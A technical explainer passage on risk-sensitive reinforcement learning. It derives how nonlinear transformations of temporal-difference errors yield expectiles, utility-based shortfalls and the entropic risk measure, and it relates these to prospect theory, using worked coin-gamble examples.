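# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning through nonlinear transformations of temporal-difference errors

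## Temporal-difference learning and what it means to be sensitive to risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most algorithms aim to maximize the average reward. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the agent also responds to how much outcomes vary around that average. A cautious agent gives up some expected reward to avoid bad outcomes, while a bold one does so for a chance at unusually good ones. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a basis for decisions and that most researchers had ignored the problem. Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proposed changing how strongly the agent reacts to its prediction errors while leaving the rewards unchanged.

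At each time step, the agent is in a state (a description of its situation), takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and a new state. If the probabilities of the next reward and state depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, learn Q-values and derive the policy from them. In actor-critic methods, a critic learns values and an actor adjusts the policy in response to the critic's errors. All of these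 methods can be model-free, meaning the agent learns from experience without first working out the probabilities of its environment.

### The temporal-difference error

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects an agent's estimates after a single step, instead of waiting until the end of an episode to add up the rewards. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* by Sutton and Barto illustrates this with a drive home. A commuter leaves the office expecting the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees rain, and estimates that she needs another 35 minutes, for a total of 40. She can use the 10-minute difference between the two predictions to correct her first estimate immediately, without waiting until she gets home.

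In symbols, the TD error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and r + γV(s′) is the target. The standard update is

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ,

where the step size α lies between 0 and 1. With α = ½, the commuter would raise her first estimate from 30 to 35. Twice the error gives twice the correction. It is this proportionality that Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference*, question, partly because biological studies have found nonlinear relations between errors and updates.

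What does the standard update learn? Suppose the current estimate is v and the target is a random quantity X. The average correction is then

α E[X − v] = α(E[X] − v).

It is positive when v lies below the expected target, negative when v lies above it, and zero exactly when v = E[X], so E[X] is the fixed point. The estimate converges to E[X] if α shrinks at a suitable rate and keeps fluctuating around it if α stays constant. The formula depends on X only through its mean, so two states whose targets have the same mean end up with the same value, even if the targets differ in variance or worst case.

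### A gamble and a sure payment

Consider an agent with one decision to make. It can take a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, or a sure payment of 4. The episode then ends, so the target is simply the payoff. For the gamble, the average correction is

½α(10 − V) + ½α(0 − V) = α(5 − V),

and V settles at 5. The sure payment gets a value of 4, and an agent that picks the higher value gambles. Now change the gamble's payoffs to 1,000 and −990. The mean is still 5, and the standard agent, once it has learned that mean, still gambles.

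*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes agents by their certainty equivalent, the sure amount an agent values as much as a gamble. A risk-neutral agent values the 10-or-0 gamble at 5, a risk-averse agent values it below 5, and a risk-seeking agent values it above 5. An agent prefers the sure 4 only if its certainty equivalent is below 4, so an agent with a certainty equivalent of 4.5 is risk-averse but still gambles.

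Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, instead test whether the agent prefers to diversify. For example, one gamble might pay 10 if a coin lands heads, and another 10 if the same coin lands tails. Half a share in each guarantees 5. By their definition, an agent is risk-averse if it values this mixture above either gamble alone. Such an agent's certainty equivalent for each gamble must be below 5, so the two definitions agree in this example.

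An agent also needs a rule for turning values into choices. Studies of people and animals often assume a softmax rule, which the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes. Under this rule, the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value divided by a "temperature". At a temperature of 1, an agent that values a gamble at 5 and a sure payment at 4 gambles about 73% of the time. It sometimes takes the sure payment because the choice rule is noisy, not because it is averse to risk.

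The most cautious alternative to the mean is the worst case, which Heger's algorithm optimises. It values the gamble at 0. Neuneier and Mihatsch thought this criterion too restrictive for most real tasks, because it gives full weight to events that practically never happen. They remark that an investment manager who followed it would never invest. They wanted a criterion that could be adjusted between the mean and the worst case, and also towards risk-seeking.

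### Chance and ignorance

Even an agent that knows the coin is fair does not know whether the next toss will pay 10 or 0. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it remains even when the agent fully knows the environment. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives the example of Tetris, where the shape of the next piece is random even to someone who knows the rules. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment, and it shrinks with more data. According to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), aleatoric uncertainty in a TD target can come from randomness in the rewards, the transitions between states, and the agent's own choice of actions.

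*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) splits the average squared difference between the target and a prediction into two parts. The part that would remain for the best possible predictor is aleatoric, and the rest is epistemic. For the coin gamble, a prediction of 3 has an average squared error of ½·7² + ½·3² = 29. The best possible prediction, 5, still has an error of 25, so 25 of the 29 is aleatoric and the other 4, which learning can remove, is epistemic.

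Risk sensitivity here means an attitude to chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. *A unified uncertainty-aware exploration* (2024) describes pessimism about chance as giving a risk-averse policy and optimism as giving a risk-seeking one. Optimism about the unknown, or epistemic uncertainty, is a common way of getting agents to explore, and it fades once the agent has seen enough. An agent that is optimistic about chance, however, keeps returning to the riskiest states, because their outcomes remain random no matter how much it learns. For much the same reason, *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration and aleatoric uncertainty to manage risk.

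During learning, the effects of chance and of inaccurate value estimates are hard to separate. The target contains V(s′), which is an estimate, so a large δ early in training may only mean that the agent has not yet learned about the next state. A function applied to δ therefore transforms errors from inaccurate estimates as well as those from chance.

Lack of data can also make an agent with a risk-neutral update rule look risk-averse. If the standard agent starts with α = 0.1 and V = 5 for the gamble and draws three zeros in a row, which happens one time in eight, its estimate falls to 4.5, then 4.05, then about 3.65. If it always picks the option with the higher estimated value, it then takes the sure 4 every time, so its estimate of the gamble never recovers. Anyone who infers an agent's attitude to risk from its choices has to rule out this explanation.

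### Four places for a nonlinearity

Standard TD learning is linear in the rewards and the values. To make the agent sensitive to the spread of outcomes, a designer has to apply a nonlinear transformation to the reward, the whole return, the value being learned, or the TD error.

Transforming the reward means replacing r with g(r) and then learning as usual. With a square root for g, the gamble is worth ½√10 ≈ 1.58 and the sure payment √4 = 2, so the agent chooses the sure payment. Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, point out that the usual convergence results still hold as long as g is bounded. But because g acts on each payment separately, it also changes choices that involve no chance. Without discounting, ten certain payments of 1 count as 10, while a single certain payment of 10 counts as about 3.16. Neuneier and Mihatsch also objected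 that punishing large losses more than small ones in this way requires considerable prior knowledge of the task.

Applying a utility function to the whole return solves the problem with separate payments, but it makes the best choice depend on past rewards. With the square root as the utility function, an agent that has earned nothing so far still prefers the sure 4. An agent that has already earned 100 gambles, because √104 ≈ 10.198 is less than the average of √110 and √100, which is about 10.244. The state and the options are the same in both cases, so a policy based only on the current state is no longer enough. Neuneier and Mihatsch note that subtracting a penalty for the variance of the return also destroys the Markov property.

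Exponential utilities avoid this difficulty because past earnings only multiply the utility of every option by the same factor. But with discounting, the best policy may change over time, and in 1998 Neuneier and Mihatsch saw no way to learn it model-free. Delétang and colleagues explain that learning is hard because converting the expected utility back into units of reward puts a logarithm outside the expectation, so a single sample gives no unbiased estimate of the result. One of the algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning the exponentiated value and taking the logarithm afterwards.

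Their worked example shows how much an exponential criterion can change the values of actions. A safe action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent where it is. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of moving the agent permanently to a state with a reward of −10 at every step, for a discounted total of −100 at γ = 0.9. The risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it chooses the risky one. Under the exponential criterion, the safe action is worth 0 and the risky one −47.59. The 1% chance of entering the bad state accounts for nearly all of the drop in the risky action's value.

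A third option is to transform the value being learned nonlinearly. Van Hasselt and colleagues propose "power discounting", which in its simplest form replaces γv with (v + 1)^γ − 1 when v is positive, and so shrinks large values proportionally more than small ones. Suppose that the gamble leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or to the end of the episode, and the sure option leads to a state worth 4. At γ = 0.5 the gamble is worth 1.16 and the sure option 1.24, so the agent chooses the sure option. At γ = 0.9 the values are 3.83 and 3.26, so it chooses the gamble. The parameter γ therefore sets both how patient the agent is and how cautious it is.

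Some deep reinforcement-learning systems compress the whole target with a function h, and undo the compression on the next state's value before using it in a new target. They do this because scores differ enormously between Atari games, for instance, and compressed values may be easier for neural networks to represent. But the average of the compressed payoffs is lower than the compressed average payoff. If h is a square root, the coin gamble gives 1.58 for the first and 2.24 for the second. The compression may therefore make agents somewhat risk-averse, even if their designers wanted only a convenient scale.

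That leaves the TD error itself. Rewards and values stay in their original units, and the update becomes

V(s) ← V(s) + αf(δ).

Neuneier and Mihatsch compare their version to the learning of an "optimistic (pessimistic) person", who gives extra weight to experiences that turn out better (or worse) than expected. If the agent halves its positive errors and multiplies its negative ones by 1.5, the coin's errors of +5 and −5 at V = 5 become +2.5 and −7.5. The average correction is then −2.5α, so 5 is no longer a fixed point and the estimate falls.

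The error measures an outcome against the agent's current expectation, so a payoff of 10 gives a positive error if the agent expects 5 and a negative one if it expects 12. Shen and colleagues contrast this with expected utility theory, which applies its function to the absolute outcome, and they argue that people usually judge outcomes relative to some reference value. If every payoff in the example goes up by 100, the agent with square-root rewards switches from the sure payment to the gamble, by the same calculation as for the agent that had already earned 100. An agent that transforms errors makes the same choice as before, because its estimates also rise by 100 and its errors stay the same size.

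The drawback is that the reference point moves while the agent learns. One line of algebra gives the value that the standard agent learns. With a nonlinear f, it is harder to determine which estimate makes the average of f(δ) zero, and whether the agent reaches that estimate while the values in its targets are also changing. Choosing f also involves a tradeoff. If f flattens out for large errors, one extreme reward cannot move the estimate far, but the agent could also give too little weight to the rare disasters that a cautious agent most needs to learn about.

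We can answer such questions mathematically for idealised agents, but we need experiments to find out whether trained agents, people and neurons behave as the equations predict. The coin gamble alone would not settle this, because an agent that transforms rewards and one that transforms errors can both choose the sure 4. Mahajan and Seymour describe how Niv and colleagues fitted three models to the same choices by human volunteers: standard TD learning, a nonlinear utility of reward, and unequal weights for positive and negative errors.

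## Theory: the value an agent learns when its errors are transformed

The standard agent's estimate settles where the average TD error is zero. If the agent instead updates by V ← V + αf(δ), the average correction is αE[f(X − V)], where X is the target. The fixed point is then the value m that satisfies

E[f(X − m)] = 0.

Suppose that f is continuous and strictly increasing, with f(0) = 0. Raising the estimate m lowers every error X − m, so the average of f(X − m) falls. That average is positive when m is below the worst payoff, because every error is then positive, and negative when m is above the best payoff. It therefore crosses zero exactly once, at a value of m between the worst and best payoffs. The average update pushes the estimate toward this value from either side.

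A sure payment of 4 leaves no error at V = 4, so the agent values it at 4 whatever f is. The fixed point m for a gamble is therefore the agent's certainty equivalent. Multiplying f by a positive constant changes how fast the agent learns but not the value it reaches. If f were flat on either side of zero, so that the agent used only the sign of each error and moved up one notch after a win and down one after a loss, the updates for the coin gamble would cancel at every estimate between 0 and 10, and the gamble would have no definite value.

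### The two-slope rule

Neuneier and Mihatsch arrived at their rule after finding fault with the alternatives. Besides the problems with utilities of the return and with transformed rewards, they considered adding past rewards to the description of the state. That enlarges the problem the agent has to solve, and it is not always clear what to add. Changing only the update avoids both difficulties. Their function has a single parameter κ between −1 and 1:

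f(δ) = (1 − κ)δ if δ > 0, and (1 + κ)δ if δ < 0.

The agent described earlier, which halves its positive errors and multiplies its negative ones by 1.5, has κ = 0.5. As its estimate of the coin gamble falls from 5, wins become bigger surprises and losses smaller ones. For any κ, the two balance when

½(1 − κ)(10 − m) − ½(1 + κ)m = 0, which gives m = 5(1 − κ).

With κ = 0.5, the agent values the gamble at 2.5. At that value, the errors are +7.5 and −2.5, which the rule transforms into +3.75 and −3.75. An agent with κ = −0.5 values the same gamble at 7.5 and would turn down a sure 7 to play it.

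The agent takes the sure 4 when the gamble's value, 5(1 − κ), falls below 4, which happens when κ exceeds 0.2. Between 0 and 0.2 it is risk-averse but still gambles. As κ approaches 1 the value approaches 0, the worst case, and as κ approaches −1 it approaches 10, the best case. At the endpoints themselves, the equation no longer has a unique solution. At κ = 1, for example, the agent ignores good surprises, so the worst case satisfies the equation, as Neuneier and Mihatsch remark, but so does every lower number. An estimate that starts at −3 therefore stays at −3.

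In a longer task, the same condition must hold for every state and action, and the target also includes the value of the next state. Neuneier and Mihatsch bounded how much expected return a cautious agent gives up in such a task. For κ between 0 and 1, the loss is at most proportional to κ and to the gap between the best achievable expected return and the best achievable worst-case return. If nothing in the task is random, the gap is zero and the agent loses nothing.

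### Expectiles and disappointment

The two-slope rule learns a quantity that statisticians already had a name for. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, define the expectile as the number m that minimises an average squared error in which overshoots and undershoots count differently. Writing τ for the weight on outcomes above m, the agent minimises

τE[(X − m)₊²] + (1 − τ)E[(m − X)₊²],

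where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

τE[(X − m)₊] = (1 − τ)E[(m − X)₊].

The two-slope condition is the expectile equation with 1 − κ in place of τ and 1 + κ in place of 1 − τ. Dividing both by 2, so that they add up to 1, gives τ = (1 − κ)/2. A risk-neutral agent (κ = 0) therefore has τ = ½ and learns the mean, while an agent with κ = 0.5 learns the 0.25-expectile.

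The two-slope update works because a single observed target gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the average loss, and the update takes a small step down that estimated slope. Statisticians call a risk measure elicitable if it minimises an average loss. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, is not elicitable. To learn it, Luo and Delage's agent keeps a fast-moving estimate of the cutoff between the worst outcomes and the rest, and a slower estimate of the average below that cutoff.

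Expectiles with κ ≥ 0 are also coherent, which means they satisfy four conditions often required of a risk measure. A mix of two gambles is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. Better outcomes never lower the value. Adding a sure amount to every outcome adds that amount to the value, and multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the value by that number. Luo and Delage note that the expectile is the only coherent risk measure that is elicitable.

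Under the condition on multiplication, an agent that refuses 10-or-0 in favour of 4 also refuses 10 cents or nothing in favour of 4 cents, and 10 million or nothing in favour of 4 million. A designer may or may not want this behaviour. It results from the kink in f at zero, which is equally sharp at every scale. A smooth f is almost straight close to zero, so an agent that uses one is nearly risk-neutral about very small gambles.

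An agent with κ > 0 can equally be described as pessimistic about probabilities. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the fact that such an expectile is the lowest mean obtainable from a certain set of altered probabilities. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) describes the set using a game against an adversary who may pick any event and multiply its odds by a fixed factor, which is (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) in terms of κ. The adversary lowers the mean most by picking the outcomes that fall below the agent's own valuation. With κ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the odds of getting nothing from the coin go from 1:1 to 3:1. The mean under those odds is ¼·10 = 2.5, which is the value the agent learned.

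In Gul's 1991 theory of disappointment aversion, people compare each outcome with the value of the gamble itself, and falling short hurts more than an equal excess pleases. Bellini and colleagues, who approached expectiles from economics, proved that Gul's valuations are expectiles of utility. They also proved that an agent learning from unequally weighted errors learns an expectile of its rewards, so the value it learns is also the threshold below which a reward disappoints it.

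They also showed that, under a few standard conditions, a decision-maker values rewards by such an expectile exactly when it dislikes combining gambles that disappoint in the same circumstances. Suppose that an agent with κ = 0.5 holds a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads. A second bet on heads and an equal bet on tails are each worth 2.5 to the agent on their own. Adding the bet on heads brings the total to 20 or 0, which the agent values at 5, while adding the bet on tails brings it to a sure 10.

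One test can measure κ in an agent that has finished learning and values rewards at face value. The agent chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 or nothing, and the chance of winning is raised until the agent is indifferent. Bellini and colleagues' formula gives that chance as (1 + κ)/2, whatever the gamble's two payoffs are, as long as the sure amount is halfway between them. An agent with κ = 0.5 is indifferent at a 75% chance of winning, and one with κ = 0.2 at 60%.

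### From two slopes to any increasing function

The two-slope function is one member of a much larger family. Shen and colleagues start from a valuation function ρ, which assigns a number to every random outcome, and they ask only two things of it:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as good as Y in every event, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + y) = ρ(X) + y for every sure amount y.

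These two axioms are among the four coherence conditions. Dropping the other two allows for agents that seek risk and agents whose attitude to risk changes with the size of the stakes. If a valuation assigns zero to a payoff of zero, the two axioms still ensure that it lies between the worst and best outcomes. Shen and colleagues call such a valuation a "subjective mean".

To get valuations that an agent can learn, they use the utility-based shortfall, which comes from mathematical finance. Given an increasing function u and an acceptance level x₀, it is the largest amount m for which

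E[u(X − m)] ≥ x₀.

One can think of m as the most that could be subtracted from each outcome of the gamble while leaving it acceptable. Subtracting 2.5 from the coin gamble leaves 7.5 or −2.5, and the agent with κ = 0.5 is indifferent between that gamble and receiving nothing. Definitions in finance usually reverse the sign. *Gradient-based Stochastic Optimization of Utility-based Shortfall Risk* (Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat, 2026) defines the shortfall as the least cash that must be added to a position to reduce its expected loss to a threshold.

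If u is continuous and strictly increasing, and m exists, the inequality becomes the equation E[u(X − m)] = x₀. This is the fixed-point condition again, with f(δ) = u(δ) − x₀. A linear u gives the mean, a piecewise-linear u with two slopes gives an expectile, and an exponential u gives the entropic risk measure.

A convex risk measure satisfies the two axioms above and never penalises diversification. Gupte and colleagues note that the utility-based shortfall is the only elicitable convex risk measure among those that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes. A designer who wants an agent to learn a cautious valuation of this kind by reducing an average loss on one estimate therefore has to choose a shortfall. If the valuation must also scale with the stakes, only the expectiles remain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) relied on the expectile's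 membership in the shortfall family to train agents that hedge financial options.

A poorly chosen acceptance level x₀ can change the agent's preferences in ways unrelated to risk. With u(x) = x and x₀ = 1, the agent values the coin gamble at 4 and the sure 4 at 3. Both values drop by 1, so its choice is the same as before. In a longer task, however, the agent loses 1 at every step, so it comes to prefer short episodes. Setting x₀ = u(0), which makes f(0) = 0, removes this effect.

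For learning in a Markov decision process, Shen and colleagues put the transformation into Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[u(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) − x₀].

The function u is applied to the ordinary TD error, and the method remains model-free. The Q-values converge to the solution of the fixed-point equation if the slope of u stays between two positive bounds and certain other conditions hold.

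Learning Q-values also keeps the agent from treating its own exploration as a risk, which happens when it learns V directly. Suppose that in some state one action pays a sure 10 and another a sure 0, and that the agent is still exploring and picks between them by tossing a coin. With κ = 0.5, an agent that learns V(s) values the state at 2.5 rather than the average of 5. An agent that learns Q-values instead values the two actions at 10 and 0. Luo and Delage take the plain average over the next action before measuring risk, partly because an agent that treats its own exploration as a risk may explore too little.

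### Why the curvature of f sets the attitude to risk

Let μ be the expected target, and suppose that f is concave, meaning that it bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, so

E[f(X − μ)] ≤ f(E[X − μ]) = f(0) = 0.

If an agent starts with the correct mean, its average correction is therefore negative or zero, so its fixed point cannot lie above μ. For a convex f, the inequality reverses and the fixed point cannot lie below μ. The two-slope function is concave when κ > 0 because its slope drops from 1 + κ to 1 − κ as the error rises past zero.

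A similar argument covers the definition of risk aversion that Shen and colleagues prefer, in terms of diversification. Let X and Y be two gambles with values m and n. Because f is concave,

f(½(X + Y) − ½(m + n)) ≥ ½f(X − m) + ½f(Y − n).

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. An agent whose estimate for the half-and-half mixture is ½(m + n) will therefore, on average, raise that estimate or leave it unchanged. So the mixture's value is at least the average of the values of its parts.

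Many functions bend one way for positive errors and the other way for negative ones. *On Average Risk-sensitive Markov Control Processes* (2014) notes that the theory allows this and that the resulting mixed risk attitudes are useful for describing people. For example, if the agent cubes its errors, the coin's errors of +5 and −5 at an estimate of 5 still cancel, so the agent appears risk-neutral. A 10% chance of 10 has a mean of 1, but the probability-weighted cubes cancel at an estimate of about 3.25. The agent therefore values this gamble at more than three times its mean, which an experiment using only fair coins would not reveal.

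### Transformed errors as distorted probabilities

For gambles with two outcomes, it is possible to calculate exactly which probabilities a risk-neutral agent would have to believe in to arrive at the same value. Let the better outcome x₁ have probability p and the worse outcome x₂ have probability 1 − p. If the agent learns the value m, define the subjective probability w(p) by

m = w(p)x₁ + (1 − w(p))x₂.

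Under the two-slope rule the fixed point satisfies

p(1 − κ)(x₁ − m) = (1 − p)(1 + κ)(m − x₂).

Collecting the terms in m and reading off the weight on x₁ gives

w(p) = p(1 − κ) / [p(1 − κ) + (1 − p)(1 + κ)].

The agent's subjective odds of the better outcome are the true odds multiplied by (1 − κ)/(1 + κ), the inverse of the factor in the adversary's game. With κ = 0.5, the agent behaves as if a 50% chance of the better outcome were 25% and a 90% chance were 75%.

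By the formula, a rare worst case lowers the agent's value substantially only when κ is close to 1. If a gamble pays 10 with probability 99% and otherwise nothing, the agent values it at 9.71 with κ = 0.5, at 8.39 with κ = 0.9, and at 3.32 with κ = 0.99. In Neuneier and Mihatsch's bounds, too, the guarantee that the policy is close to the worst-case optimum weakens as the worst transition becomes less probable. A designer who sets κ by how the agent treats 50/50 gambles could therefore badly misjudge how it will treat a disaster with a 1% chance.

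The agent stores one value estimate and no probabilities, and w(p) is a way of describing that estimate. With three or more outcomes, the weight on each outcome depends on whether the outcome lies above or below the learned value, so the same outcome with the same probability can have different weights in different gambles.

### Prospect theory

The two-slope rule distorts probabilities differently than people do. In prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), decision weights are generally lower than the true probabilities, except that low probabilities get too much weight. The two-slope rule underweights the better outcome at every probability when κ > 0 and overweights it at every probability when κ < 0, so no single κ makes an agent both overvalue lottery tickets and undervalue near-certainties.

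Functions with two bends can do this. Shen and colleagues consider

f(δ) = k₊δ^l₊ for δ ≥ 0, and −k₋(−δ)^l₋ for δ < 0.

When both exponents equal the same number l, the fixed-point condition for two outcomes can be solved by hand:

w/(1 − w) = (k₊/k₋)^(1/l) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/l).

The constants k₊ and k₋ shift the odds, as κ does, while the exponent l compresses or stretches them. With l = 1, k₊ = 1 − κ and k₋ = 1 + κ, the formula reduces to the two-slope result. Shen and colleagues give one example that squares the errors while keeping their sign, with k₊ = 0.5 and k₋ = 1, and another that takes square roots, with k₊ = 1 and k₋ = 1.5. The resulting weights are as follows.

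| True chance of the better outcome | Two slopes, κ = 0.5 | Squared errors | Square-root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 6.6% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 41% | 31% |
| 90% | 75% | 68% | 97% |
| 99% | 97% | 88% | 99.98% |

When a win is rare, the estimate lies close to the losing payoff, so a win produces a large error and a loss a small one. Squaring gives the large error much more weight relative to the small one, so the rare win raises the estimate. When losses are rare, squaring lowers the estimate for the same reason. Taking square roots has the opposite effect and makes the agent nearly insensitive to rare events of either kind.

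Psychologists already use the equation for w. *Probabilistic Inference* describes a weighting function, due to Zhang and Maloney, that is a straight line when both probabilities are expressed as log-odds. A slope below 1 gives the inverse-S curve of prospect theory, and a slope above 1 gives an S. In the formula above the slope is 1/l, so squared errors give a slope of 0.5 and a multiplier, (k₊/k₋)^(1/l), of √0.5, or about 0.71. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* quotes medians from Gonzalez and Wu's participants of 0.44 for the slope and 0.77 for the multiplier. The curve for squared errors crosses the diagonal at exactly one third, and Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, puts the crossing point for people at about 1/3. The agreement is striking for a function with round-number parameters, but it concerns only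 the shape of the curve and is not evidence that people square their prediction errors.

Prelec connects the inverse-S curve to the "fourfold pattern", in which people seek risk when gains are improbable or losses probable, and avoid it when gains are probable or losses improbable. The squared-error agent shows all four attitudes. It values a 5% chance of winning 10 at 1.40, above the mean of 0.5, and a 95% chance at 7.55, below the mean of 9.5. It values a 5% chance of losing 10 at −2.45, so it would pay more than 2 to insure against a loss that averages 0.5. It values a 95% chance of losing 10 at −8.60, so it would choose that gamble over a sure loss of 9, even though the gamble loses 9.5 on average.

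Shen and colleagues instead match the squared-error function to prospect theory's weighting of gains and the square-root function to its weighting of losses. The second match does not fit the fourfold pattern, in which people are typically risk-averse about improbable losses. The square-root agent values a 5% chance of losing 10 at −0.06, so it would pay almost nothing for insurance. This mismatch affects how to interpret their investment experiment, in which the functions fitted to most participants curved the way the square root does.

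The confusion arises easily because prospect theory also has an S-shaped function. Kahneman and Tversky's value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, like the square-root function. But they apply it to gains and losses and add the probability weights separately. When the agent applies a function of that shape to its TD errors, the function also determines the probability weights, which distort probabilities in the opposite direction from prospect theory's.

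*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) allows one weighting function for gains and another for losses. A shortfall with a fixed f cannot have two, because translation invariance makes a gamble between −10 and 0 equivalent to one between 0 and 10 with 10 subtracted. As a result, the squared-error agent's version of the fourfold pattern is slightly asymmetric. The agent overweights a loss at any probability up to two thirds, whereas Prelec describes a curve that gives equal weight to equally probable gains and losses, and so changes from overweighting to underweighting at about a third for both.

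### What a utility of rewards leaves out

Shen and colleagues compare their algorithm with one that transforms only the reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[u(r) − x₀ + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here the next state's value enters the update untransformed, so the agent averages over possible next states as the standard agent does. It is sensitive to variation in the size of individual rewards, but not to uncertainty about whether the next state will be good or bad.

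The difference appears when the rewards in the running example are spread over several steps. The gamble now leads with equal chance to a state that gives a reward of 1 on each of ten steps or to a state that gives no reward, and the sure option leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on each of four steps. There is no discounting, and x₀ = 0. Every reward is either 0 or 1, so any u with u(0) = 0 multiplies all the values by u(1). The gamble has value 5u(1) and the sure option has value 4u(1), so the agent gambles however sharply u curves.

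An agent that transforms its TD errors learns that the three states are worth 10, 0 and 4, because nothing random happens after the first step. Entering one of them therefore produces the same errors as a single payment would. With κ = 0.5, the agent values the gamble at 2.5 and takes the sure option, as before.

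## Theory: exponential transformations and the entropic risk measure

An agent that follows the two-slope rule treats a loss of 100 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. If a designer wants large losses to count for more than that, the usual choice is an exponential function. Putting an exponential into the utility-based shortfall gives the entropic risk measure,

m = (1/β) log E[exp(βX)].

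The agent is risk-averse when β is negative and risk-seeking when β is positive. The value it assigns to a gamble approaches the mean as β approaches 0, the worst outcome as β approaches minus infinity, and the best outcome as β approaches infinity. Delétang and colleagues call this value the free energy and trace its use in Markov decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972.

For the coin gamble at β = −0.1, the average of exp(βX) is ½(e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.684, so the gamble's value is −10 log 0.684 ≈ 3.80. The agent therefore takes the sure 4. It would be indifferent between the two at β ≈ −0.082. A two-slope agent with κ = 0.24 would also value the gamble at 3.80.

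Sign conventions differ between fields. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) uses "entropic risk measure" for (1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], where lower values are better. The agent ranks outcomes by the negative of this quantity, which equals the value m above with the sign of β reversed.

### Mean, variance and the size of the stakes

For small β, the entropic value is close to the mean plus a multiple of the variance. Writing μ for the mean,

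m = μ + (1/β) log E[exp(β(X − μ))].

The average inside the logarithm is about 1 + ½β²Var(X), because the first-order term averages to zero. Its logarithm is about ½β²Var(X), and dividing by β gives

m ≈ μ + (β/2)Var(X).

The coin gamble has a variance of 25, so the approximation is 5 − 0.05·25 = 3.75, close to the exact 3.80. Shen and colleagues print the expansion without the factor of one half, which would give 2.5. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) include the factor in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*.

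The approximation is exact if X is Gaussian. For other distributions, it can be badly wrong when β times the spread of outcomes is large in magnitude. At β = −1, it gives the coin gamble a value of −7.5, which is below the worst payoff, while the exact entropic value is 0.69.

The parameter β has units of one over reward, so a designer who switches from dollars to cents has to divide it by 100 to keep the agent's preferences the same. *RASR* (2022) lists this dependence on scale among the measure's drawbacks, along with the difficulty of interpreting β. At β = −0.1, an agent offered 1 or 0 on a fair coin values the gamble at 0.49 and prefers it to a sure 0.4. If the rewards are multiplied by 100 and β is unchanged, the agent values the gamble at 6.93 and would much rather have a sure 40. No prize can raise the gamble's value above 10 log 2 ≈ 6.93, because the payoff is 0 half of the time,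 when exp(βX) is 1, so the average of exp(βX) never falls below ½.

The exponential also makes the agent far more sensitive to rare, large losses. Consider a gamble that pays 10 with probability 99% and −100 otherwise, so its mean is 8.9. The two-slope agent with κ = 0.24 values it at about 8.2. The entropic agent with β = −0.1 values the coin gamble the same as the two-slope agent does, but it values this one at about −54, because the loss contributes 0.01·e¹⁰ ≈ 220 to the average of exp(βX) and the gain contributes only 0.36.

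As with expectiles, one can describe this caution as a game against an adversary who changes the probabilities. Noorani and colleagues use a standard duality result, which for β < 0 reads

m = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/|β|) KL(q, p) }.

Here p are the true probabilities, q are the adversary's, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q, which measures how far q departs from p. The adversary can choose any probabilities for the possible outcomes but incurs a penalty for distorting them, whereas the expectile's adversary could distort them without penalty up to a fixed limit. For the coin at β = −0.1, the adversary does best by cutting the chance of winning from 50% to about 27%. This lowers the mean to 2.69 and adds a penalty of 1.11, for a total of 3.80.

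### Why a single sample gives a biased estimate

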